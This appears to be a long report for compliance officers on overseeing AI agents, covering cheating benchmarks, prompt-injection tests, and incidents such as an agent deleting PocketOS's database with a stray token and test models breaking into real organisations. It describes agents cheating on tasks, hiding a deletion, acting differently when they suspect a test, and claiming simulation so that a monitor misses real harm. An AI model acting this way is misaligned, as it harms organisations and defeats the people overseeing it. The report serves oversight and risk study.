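The choice of model may matter more than the wording of the policy. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

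OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs. At the high end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Nobody has shown that these rates carry over to insurance claims. If they do, and 100 of the claims agent's payments each day offer a tempting shortcut, an agent built on GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about once a day, one built on Opus 5.5 about four times, and one built on Gemini 3.8 Flash about 63 times. The insurer could probably find and correct one bad payment a day by checking samples, but it shouldn't use an agent that makes 63 a day for this work.

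The difference between 0.8% and 4.1% is much less informative. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, so with 25 scenarios a rate of 0.8% could mean as little as one run in 125. Other tests give different figures. *CheatBench* (2026), the Center for AI Safety's benchmark, covers ten categories of task, including mathematical research and office work. IT Brew reports that Opus 5.5 did best with 11% and the next model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 39%. Grok and Gemini models did badly on both tests, so a buyer can be fairly confident in avoiding the worst models, but a few percentage points aren't a good basis for choosing between two good ones.

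A model that rarely cheats may still be easy for outsiders to manipulate. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon did best in Gray Swan's tests of hidden malicious instructions, such as white text in a repair invoice. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Argon, 2.5% against Carbon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google has models near the top of one ranking and at the bottom of another, so the insurer needs to ask a supplier exactly which model its product uses and which one takes over when that model is unavailable. An agent that reads strangers' invoices needs a model that does well on both tests.

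Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes them harder for outsiders to check. It says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. It has also developed 12 other benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks, although Nvidia's poor results suggest that this work hasn't biased the rankings much in Nvidia's favour.

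### When an agent suspects a test

A test before launch can make an AI agent seem more or less compliant than it would be at work. The agent may behave better if it suspects someone is checking its conduct, or worse if it thinks the people and systems around it are fake and therefore believes it can't hurt anyone.

Both problems affected AISI's 100 challenges. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs mentioned a possible alignment evaluation, a test of the model's conduct. Anthropic's later models mentioned one far more often and attacked far less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate might be too high. The difficulty may be growing, since OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model can detect evaluations.

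An AI agent could easily spot an insurer's tests. Fifty invented claims might arrive in one minute, all from people with no earlier correspondence and all just above the payment limit. Old claims with the personal details changed would be more convincing, especially if the insurer mixed difficult cases with a normal day's work. The insurer could also add a few invented claims to the live queue and have the payment system block any payments. The testers should search the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, though an agent can suspect one without writing it down.

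Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. That seems right for companies too, because Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation when its target was real. A good result is weaker evidence if the agent had noticed it was being tested.

### What a compliance officer can infer from a result

Suppose the insurer gives its claims agent 300 test claims that it could close faster by splitting a payment. The agent splits 60 payments when it has no rule against splitting and 3 when it has one. The officer can infer that the rule helps a good deal but that the agent will still sometimes break it. This justifies keeping the rule and adding a limit on the total paid on each claim.

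The officer can't infer that the agent will split 1% of payments in real use. Even if the test claims were perfectly typical, 3 out of 300 would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. If the agent had split none, the true rate in similar cases could still be about 1%. The result is also weak evidence of how the agent would treat other rules, or how it would act when it can read notes in which another copy split a payment and the system accepted it. The insurer should therefore test the agent with realistic shared notes, including a few bad examples.

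A rule that works 99% of the time may be enough when mistakes are easy to correct. But no realistic number of successful tests would justify relying on a rule alone to protect the only copy of the insurer's records.

It is still unclear whether agents follow rules as reliably as trained staff. The studies by Vaid, by Järviniemi and colleagues, and by Bandara and colleagues didn't test people on the same tasks. Clerks under pressure to close claims also split payments. The insurer could find out by giving its own clerks the same 300 claims, which would also provide the baseline that American prosecutors ask about.

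## Can people intervene before the damage is done?

Because agents sometimes break rules they understand, companies often rely on a person to catch violations. That person has to notice and understand the problem, then act before the harm becomes permanent. In several recent incidents, nobody was watching or the damage happened within seconds.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live data its customers depend on. The founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

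The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where engineers try out changes, when it hit a mismatch in login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. This required an API token, a kind of password for software, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent one command, Railway's system required no confirmation, and the database was deleted nine seconds later.

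The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The latest copy Crane could find was three months old. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

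In Railway's later account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database and that PocketOS has all its data back. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Good Morning America dates Railway's post to the following Tuesday, so the recovery took about four days at most. Crane says every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

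The most important missing check was a delay. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion command sent by software, as the agent's was, took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to software. The delay is probably more useful than a confirmation request. An engineer who saw "Delete the staging volume to fix a login problem?" might well have approved it, but would almost certainly have noticed a missing database within two days.

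PocketOS was also lucky in what the agent deleted. In the Railway help forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had lost data from inside a database asked for the same recovery. A reply said the case was very different because PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume, and Railway keeps safeguards for volume deletions.

Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane confirms that the agent's instructions did include such rules. Similarly, in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives. According to Fortune (2025), it did so during a freeze on changes and despite instructions not to proceed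 without human approval. In both cases the agent was only instructed to ask first, and nothing in the software held the action until someone answered.

### A lost television season and an Amazon outage

The Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, a television competition, lost its finished season a few weeks before release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, from October 2026, cites claims by the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources that an AI agent with access to the production server deleted the episodes. The backup system had failed, so nobody could recover the edit, and the editors have to cut the whole season again from the raw footage.

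TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Both accounts could be true if somebody gave an agent too much access, but it is also possible that no agent was involved. The failed backup is the only undisputed part of the story. Neither account includes a timeline, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone could have stopped the deletion.

The facts are clearer for an outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in December 2025. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire, the newspaper reported a 13-hour interruption. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs approval from two people. But it had the permissions of the employee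 operating it, which were wider than expected because of a human error.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "not AI", and that somebody had misconfigured a role, which could have caused the same problem with any tool or none. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer enquired about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Financial Times also described a second incident. Amazon called that claim entirely false, and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, not at AWS.

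Amazon is right that a person made the mistake with the permissions. But excessive access often does no harm for years because most employees wouldn't think of deleting a live environment to fix a fault, whereas an agent may consider every option its login allows. The rule that two people must approve a change gave no protection here, apparently because the agent's borrowed permissions let it act without their approval.

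### Test agents that entered real systems

At Anthropic, the damage took much longer, but still nobody intervened. The company was testing how well its models could break into computers and asked them to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four incidents, covering seven test runs, models entered the systems of real organisations. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, with no human taking part.

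Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives dates for three of the incidents, the earliest in April. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, identified the three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. A fourth incident, from January, went unnoticed for more than six months and was found only in August because the first search had missed some records.

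The models behaved differently:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real and continued.
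- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the test.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed anything. They could change their passwords and repair their systems, but nobody can undo the copying of their data.

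The missing checks were fairly simple. Nobody had verified that the test machines were cut off from the internet, and nobody was monitoring the tests as they ran. Anthropic later tried its newer monitors on the records and found that those that watch a model live and block its actions caught this behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the incident as involving no real harm. A human reviewer could make the same mistake, so it seems wise to assess an agent's actions before reading its explanation.

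This account comes from Anthropic, which has already revised part of it. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had been reckless and had shown biased reasoning like that of Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating with access to Anthropic's records and staff.

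### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Long before AI agents existed, automated systems could do damage faster than their supervisors could stop them. In 2012 Knight Capital, a brokerage firm, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

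In late July 2012 Knight installed new trading code on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check the installation.

Knight had an early warning on 1 August. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails naming the old function. Nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

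When trading began at 9:30, the old function sent out orders without checking whether it had already filled them. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Senior staff noticed almost at once that an unusually large position was building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

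The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. People were watching nearly the whole time, but they had no automatic stop and no rule to disconnect first and investigate later. An escalation procedure with short time limits provides such a rule. Even a team that disconnected the system after five minutes might have lost tens of millions of dollars, so a firm trading at this speed also needs software that halts when it reaches a limit.

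### How well people review an agent's requests

In these incidents, nobody reviewed the harmful action before it happened. Experiments suggest a review would have prevented some of the damage, but far from all of it.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of them, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and private data.

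| Who decided | Share of unrequested actions blocked | Average number of requests per person | People who approved a permanent deletion when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 60% | 18 | 35% |
| An AI model first, then the user | 54% | 10 | 36% |
| The user's own rules | 40% | 11 | 59% |

Fatigue can't explain much of this, because the whole session took about 11 minutes. The rules did badly mainly because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. A company that writes "ask a person" beside every risky action may be postponing its decisions in the same way.

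Yan's participants had nothing at stake, and some may have wanted the extras. The unrequested travel insurance, for example, cost only $12. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, so the comparison between groups is not fully randomized. Trained claims clerks spending their employer's money would probably do better, but it isn't safe to assume they would catch nearly everything.

One reason people may not intervene in time is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated suggestion too much and discount evidence against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews some of the older research. In a 1999 study of a flight task, people followed automated recommendations that they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less. Dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. The effect can change over time. Judges in Kentucky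 at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their old decisions.

The effort required to intervene also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If an insurer's clerk can approve a payment with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it, the insurer is encouraging approval and should make both take equal effort.

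In their scenarios, La Malfa and colleagues imagined reviewers losing their skills, an old concern about automation. In 1983 the researcher Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less able its operator is to take over when it fails. A clerk who has approved an agent's payments for two years without assessing a claim from scratch may no longer recognise a bad one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds on Bainbridge's idea and recommends rotating reviewers, training them to notice their own fatigue, and making sure they keep practising the underlying work. Much of its evidence comes from older automation and from chatbots, so it is unclear how quickly people who supervise agents lose their skills.

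### What people do in practice

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the coding agent accept 93% of its permission requests. A perfectly careful reviewer would accept the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless, so this figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic also describes "approval fatigue", the inattention that IMDA warns about.

Many users eventually stop reviewing individual actions. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the coding agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore advises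 governments not to require approval of every action, which it thinks would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

Anthropic has an interest in fewer interruptions because it sells the agent, but other research also suggests that approving steps is only part of good supervision. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it and reviewed the result afterwards. Watching is a reasonable safeguard when an agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong program, but it is useless against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

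Approvals would be easier to manage if a company reserved them for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic examined almost a million actions by its customers' agents and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an insurer whose agent performs 10,000 actions a day would have 80 to review, which a few people could do carefully. Anthropic also estimated that 73% of actions had some human involvement, but this is an upper bound because the AI model used to classify them sometimes recorded involvement when there was none. The share was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%), although a second opinion is presumably most useful on complex tasks. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, so the figures for insurance could be quite different.

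The 80 actions are difficult to recognise. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a reviewer who approves actions one at a time can also miss a harmful sequence.

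### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports can't show how often agents work safely or how often reviewers prevent harm, because people rarely write about an agent that asked before deleting a database. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* cites a count of 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks agents performed in those months. An increase in such cases could mean only that more people were using agents.

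Anthropic's July review, unusually, gives the total number of runs. It found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But the tests asked models to attack something, so the rate is a poor guide to how often agents that process claims cause harm. A later search of about 481 million records, mostly from Anthropic's own training and testing, found no other incidents as serious as the four.

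Many incidents probably never become public. Companies have obvious reasons to keep quiet, and some don't know anything happened, like the two victims that Anthropic contacted. Public reports can also be out of date. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-summarized entry in a database of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss" but doesn't mention the recovery. A compliance officer who uses such a database should look for later statements from everyone involved.

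A company can learn more from its own near misses. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, including an attempt to change a live database. In another example based on the log, an agent hit a login error and began searching for other keys, much as the agent at PocketOS did. An insurer could similarly log every action that its limits or reviewers stopped, along with the total number of actions. After a few months, it could calculate the share of its own agents' actions that were stopped, a figure no public source can provide.

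### Where approval works and where it comes too late

Approval can prevent harm if software holds the action until somebody answers, the request describes the real effect, and there are few enough requests for people to think about each one. A large insurance payment meets these conditions fairly easily. Many other harms do not:

| Possible harm at the insurer | Can approval prevent it? | What the insurer needs beforehand |
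|---|---|---|
| One large payment to the wrong person | Usually, if the clerk sees the amount, the account and the policy | A payment system that holds the money |
| Thousands of small wrong payments within minutes | No, there are too many | An automatic halt at a daily total |
| Records deleted with a key the agent found | No, because nobody receives a request | Keys with narrow powers, a delay on deletions, and a backup elsewhere |
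| A medical file sent to a stranger | Only if every such email waits and the clerk opens the attachment | No access to files that the task doesn't require |
| A faulty update to every copy of the agent | Partly, if a second engineer checks it | A gradual rollout and a tested way to return to the old version |

Delays are underused. They make some irreversible actions reversible and give people time to notice a mistake. The insurer could hold deletions for 48 hours and payments to new accounts for one day, with little inconvenience to most customers. Delays are less practical for ordinary emails, because customers expect them quickly, so limits on what the agent can read remain the main protection against leaks.

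Backups protect only against data loss, and only if they work. The Swedish production had a backup system, and PocketOS believed it had recent backups. The insurer should therefore test its backups by restoring a complete copy to a test system every few months.

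## Do compliance functions have the power and knowledge they need?

Testing a backup takes little skill, but somebody has to insist on it when a team is hurrying to launch. A compliance officer can do that only if they hear about the agent in time, understand what it could damage and have the power to refuse approval. Recent surveys give a rough idea of how many companies have such an officer. Older research on compliance programmes is a better guide to what that officer could achieve.

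### Four surveys of AI governance

EY (2026) published a survey of AI risk and governance in September, and Deloitte published a broader one on companies' use of AI in January. KPMG asks a small group of American executives every quarter whether they have deployed agents. *Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026) gives KPMG's figures for 2025 and the size of Deloitte's sample. Compliance Week surveys compliance officers themselves, and *Inside the Mind of the CCO survey* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported the results in June.

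| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, September 2026 | Audits, assurance, consulting | 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion | 47% know that their organisation has bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster |
| Deloitte, January 2026 | Audits, consulting | 3,235 respondents in 24 countries | 21% report mature governance of agents |
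| KPMG, quarterly in 2025 | Audits, tax advice, consulting | 130 senior US executives | 11% had deployed agents in the first quarter, 42% in the third and 26% in the fourth |
| Compliance Week, June 2026 | Memberships, certification, programme assessments | Compliance officers | Most compliance teams allow the use of AI, but governance lags behind |

All four sponsors sell something to companies that worry about their governance. Their commercial interest probably affects which questions they ask and which answers they put in the headline, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

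EY's 47% is the share of respondents who know of a bypass of AI review, not the share of AI projects that skip review. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that respondents know a bypass has happened. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) describes it as happening "at some point" to meet a deadline, so one case is enough for a yes. If every company had launched 50 AI systems and respondents knew about every bypass, a 1.3% chance of bypassing review at each launch would produce the 47%. With only five launches each, the chance would have to be about 12%. The survey result fits either rate, and with 202 respondents the 47% itself could easily be off by seven points.

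Deloitte's 21% has a different weakness, because respondents judge for themselves what counts as "mature". Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) reports a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software. In that survey, 17% chose the highest level of maturity for their AI governance, but only 5% said that coordination and accountability were defined across the whole life of an AI system. Neely reports that 98% of EY's respondents have a formal AI policy. Estimates of how many large companies govern AI therefore range from nearly all to hardly any, depending on the question.

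Survey answers also depend on the respondent's job. Someone who runs AI projects will know about a skipped review, while the compliance officer may never have heard of the project. A survey of compliance officers could therefore find the fewest skipped reviews at the companies where those officers are weakest.

KPMG's figures measure how much there is to oversee, and they changed surprisingly fast. Vishnyakova attributes the 16-point fall at the end of 2025 to companies moving from pilots to systems fit for everyday use. Chance alone would not usually produce a fall that large in random samples of 130, but executives may also have become stricter about what they call deployment. Either way, a compliance department that based its staffing on the third-quarter figure would have planned for more oversight work than one that used the fourth-quarter figure.

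### The power to stop a project

Few surveys directly cover who has the authority to stop a project, but EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) does. It polled 500 leaders at American technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Half said that their AI governance or ethics leaders have full independent authority to halt an important or profitable project that fails the company's safety and ethical standards. Another 42% said that halting such a project requires the board or chief executive.

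The 50% is probably an overestimate of how often such a leader could stop a launch. The question was about formal authority, and the respondents were business leaders in general, who may not know whether their colleague's past objections succeeded. In the same poll, 85% said their company puts speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting. An officer also can't refuse a project that nobody has submitted, and respondents reported that 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight.

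Executives elsewhere describe similar priorities. IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026) covers an IBM survey of more than 3,200 executives in Europe and the Middle East. When AI deployment outpaces governance, 56% proceed within agreed risk limits and a third delay until governance is ready. Proceeding may be reasonable if software enforces the limits, but much less so if they are only written in a memo.

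In the same survey, 80% said an AI incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year, but only 40% of those reported changing their AI policy as a result. Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* points out that the others may have fixed the software or retrained staff instead. It also notes that IBM sells AI technology and consulting.

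The authority to stop an agent is of little use without the technical means to do it. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in 25 countries, all at organisations that already use agents. Only 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, and 52% monitor most or all of their agents live. Just 6% said that, for most or all of their agents, they could monitor activity, detect errors and recover from them. Where an agent had taken an incorrect action, 77% of the organisations in this small group had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. EY warns that the answers are self-reported and that the comparison doesn't show cause.

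Stopping an agent may take hours. In IBM's June survey of 2,000 technology executives (IBM, 2026), companies had an average of 54 agent incidents in a year that needed human correction. Respondents rated 17% of them, or about nine a year at an average company, as severe, which meant, among other things, that they took more than four hours to contain. In four hours, an agent that opens 12 files a minute, like the one in the invented incident at the insurer, would open nearly 2,900.

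Colleagues' attitudes also affect how much an officer can do. In a separate Deloitte survey of 662 technology leaders, only 11% named legal, compliance and risk as critical to achieving their objectives. ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance* reports that 77% of 100 British AI leaders see risk, governance and compliance processes as slowing them down. Reviews are meant to slow some work, so the 77% weren't necessarily complaining. But an officer whose colleagues see little value in compliance will need firm support from senior management, and may not get it. The title of another article by Gonzalez (2026), *Compliance officers grapple with AI risks as upper management pushes adoption*, describes pressure from those same managers.

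### What the officers know

EY's *companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025) is more useful than most surveys because EY tested executives' knowledge as well as asking how confident they felt. EY asked 975 top executives, all with some responsibility for AI, to identify the right controls for five AI risks. On average, only 12% answered correctly, and chief risk officers did no better, at 11%.

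EY decided which answers were right, and a reasonable executive might have preferred a different control. The sample covers ten or eleven roles, so it probably includes only about 90 chief risk officers, too few for the one-point difference to be meaningful. EY doesn't give a separate result for compliance officers, but they probably didn't do much better than the chief risk officers.

An officer also needs to know which agents exist. According to Neely, 26% of respondents to EY's September survey admit they can't detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. The true share may be higher, since some companies may miss agents without realising it. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 business decision-makers, 32% of whom believed that people in their company use AI in ways the compliance team would not approve.

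Compliance departments cause part of this problem. Amazon's AWS, which sells AI services, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations over nine months. Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (2026) reports that some of these organisations still use review processes designed for six-month IT projects. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. The compliance officer would therefore learn more about what teams are doing by answering faster, even if the answer were often no.

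Neely reports that 92% of the companies in EY's September survey that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) presents the survey for EY, and McLain helps lead the EY practice that sells such reviews, so the firm has an interest in this finding. Still, the result is encouraging because it suggests that a competent reviewer with access to the system will usually find something worth fixing.

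### Do compliance programmes change conduct?

Researchers have studied this question for decades without settling it, mainly because misconduct is hard to count. Suppose an insurer's staff commit 100 violations a year and the company detects 10 of them. It then sets up a good hotline and hires investigators. Violations fall to 60, but the company now detects half of them, so recorded violations rise from 10 to 30 and the programme appears to have tripled misconduct.

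Selection is the other difficulty. Some companies build a programme after a scandal, which makes programmes look worse, while others build one because their managers were already careful, which makes programmes look better. Comparing companies with and without programmes mixes both effects with the effect of the programme itself.

Formal programmes have mostly had disappointing results. In 2002 Marie McKendall and colleagues compared large American companies' ethics programmes with their violations of workplace safety law, and found no sign that the programmes reduced them. Krawiec drew on this kind of evidence when she argued that courts reward programmes for their appearance.

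Other studies suggest that the company's wider culture matters more than the programme itself. In 1999 Linda Treviño, Gary Weaver and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 employees at six large American companies. Employees reported less misconduct, and more willingness to raise problems, where they thought that leaders cared about ethics and that the company treated people fairly and followed up on reports. The results were worse where employees believed that the programme existed to protect top management from blame. The survey recorded employees' impressions, and people who like their employer may answer every question favourably.

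In 2009, Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen concluded from a survey of 999 large Australian businesses that formal systems for complying with competition and consumer law seemed to make some difference to how businesses managed compliance in practice, but that managers' commitment, oversight and resources mattered at least as much.

Most of the evidence for independence comes from neighbouring fields. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, based partly on the chief risk officer's seniority and pay relative to other executives. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less risk of extreme losses during it. Cautious banks may simply have chosen strong risk officers, although Ellul and Yerramilli tried to allow for this.

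An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoids that problem. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied factories that had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once and involved outside auditors, so it doesn't show how much independence alone would help a compliance officer. But it is good evidence that auditors report differently depending on who chooses and pays them.

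Research on hotlines shows how to deal with the detection problem. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found that American public companies whose staff used internal reporting systems more later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. A rising number of reports can therefore be a good sign. Eugene Soltes (2020) tested hotlines by contacting nearly 250 companies with invented but plausible concerns, and met obstacles to reporting at about a fifth of them. A company can cheaply test its own hotline in the same way, by having someone report a fictitious problem with an agent late on a Saturday.

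### Warnings at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, had investigators, auditors, risk officers and a hotline while its employees opened perhaps millions of accounts that customers hadn't authorised. In September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million to settle with regulators and the city of Los Angeles. It had dismissed about 5,300 people over the previous five years or so. An April 2017 report by the bank's independent directors traces what happened to the warnings.

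Branch employees had high sales targets and could lose their jobs for missing them. In 2004 the bank's internal investigators reported that cases of staff manipulating sales figures had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. They explained that employees felt unable to meet their targets without cheating. They recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the targets, but the retail bank kept them for another twelve years.

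The directors' report puts much of the blame on the bank's structure. The retail bank's own risk officer reported to the head of the retail bank, who defended the sales model. The central risk staff could ask questions but had little authority over such a profitable division, and the bank's culture was to defer to the heads of each business. Internal audit generally found that the retail bank's controls over sales practices worked. Managers treated each case as one dishonest employee, and were reassured that only about 1% of staff lost their jobs over such cases each year.

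The bank's monitoring also limited how much misconduct it could find. According to charges the OCC brought against former executives in 2020, the retail bank for a time referred employees for investigation only if they were among the most extreme 0.01–0.05% on its measures of suspicious activity. A threshold like this largely fixes the number of cases in advance, however common the misconduct is.

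The board also received misleading information. In 2015 its risk committee heard that the bank had dismissed 230 people over sales practices. The directors say they learned the much higher total only from the 2016 settlement.

Wells Fargo shows that a company can detect misconduct and punish it thousands of times without fixing the cause. An insurer could do the same with its AI claims agent. A clerk might reverse every split payment and an engineer might add a rule against each new workaround, but the agent would keep producing cases to correct if its instructions were still to close claims as quickly as possible. Wells Fargo is only one case, though, and people study it because it went so badly, so it can't show how often compliance functions fail.

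### Authority, staffing and technical help

The Wells Fargo case suggests that an officer who can stop an agent also needs the right to challenge its goal. After a set number of similar incidents, perhaps three in a month, the product owner should have to change the agent's instructions, targets or permissions, or explain to someone senior why they haven't. The officer should also send incident figures directly to the board, so that executives can't leave any out.

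The surveys imply that many companies would have to create the authority to halt a project. Even in EY's favourable poll, half of the respondents didn't report a governance leader with full independent power to do so. Research on compliance programmes gives some reason to think that the officer's rank and pay matter, and that a title achieves little without visible support from senior managers.

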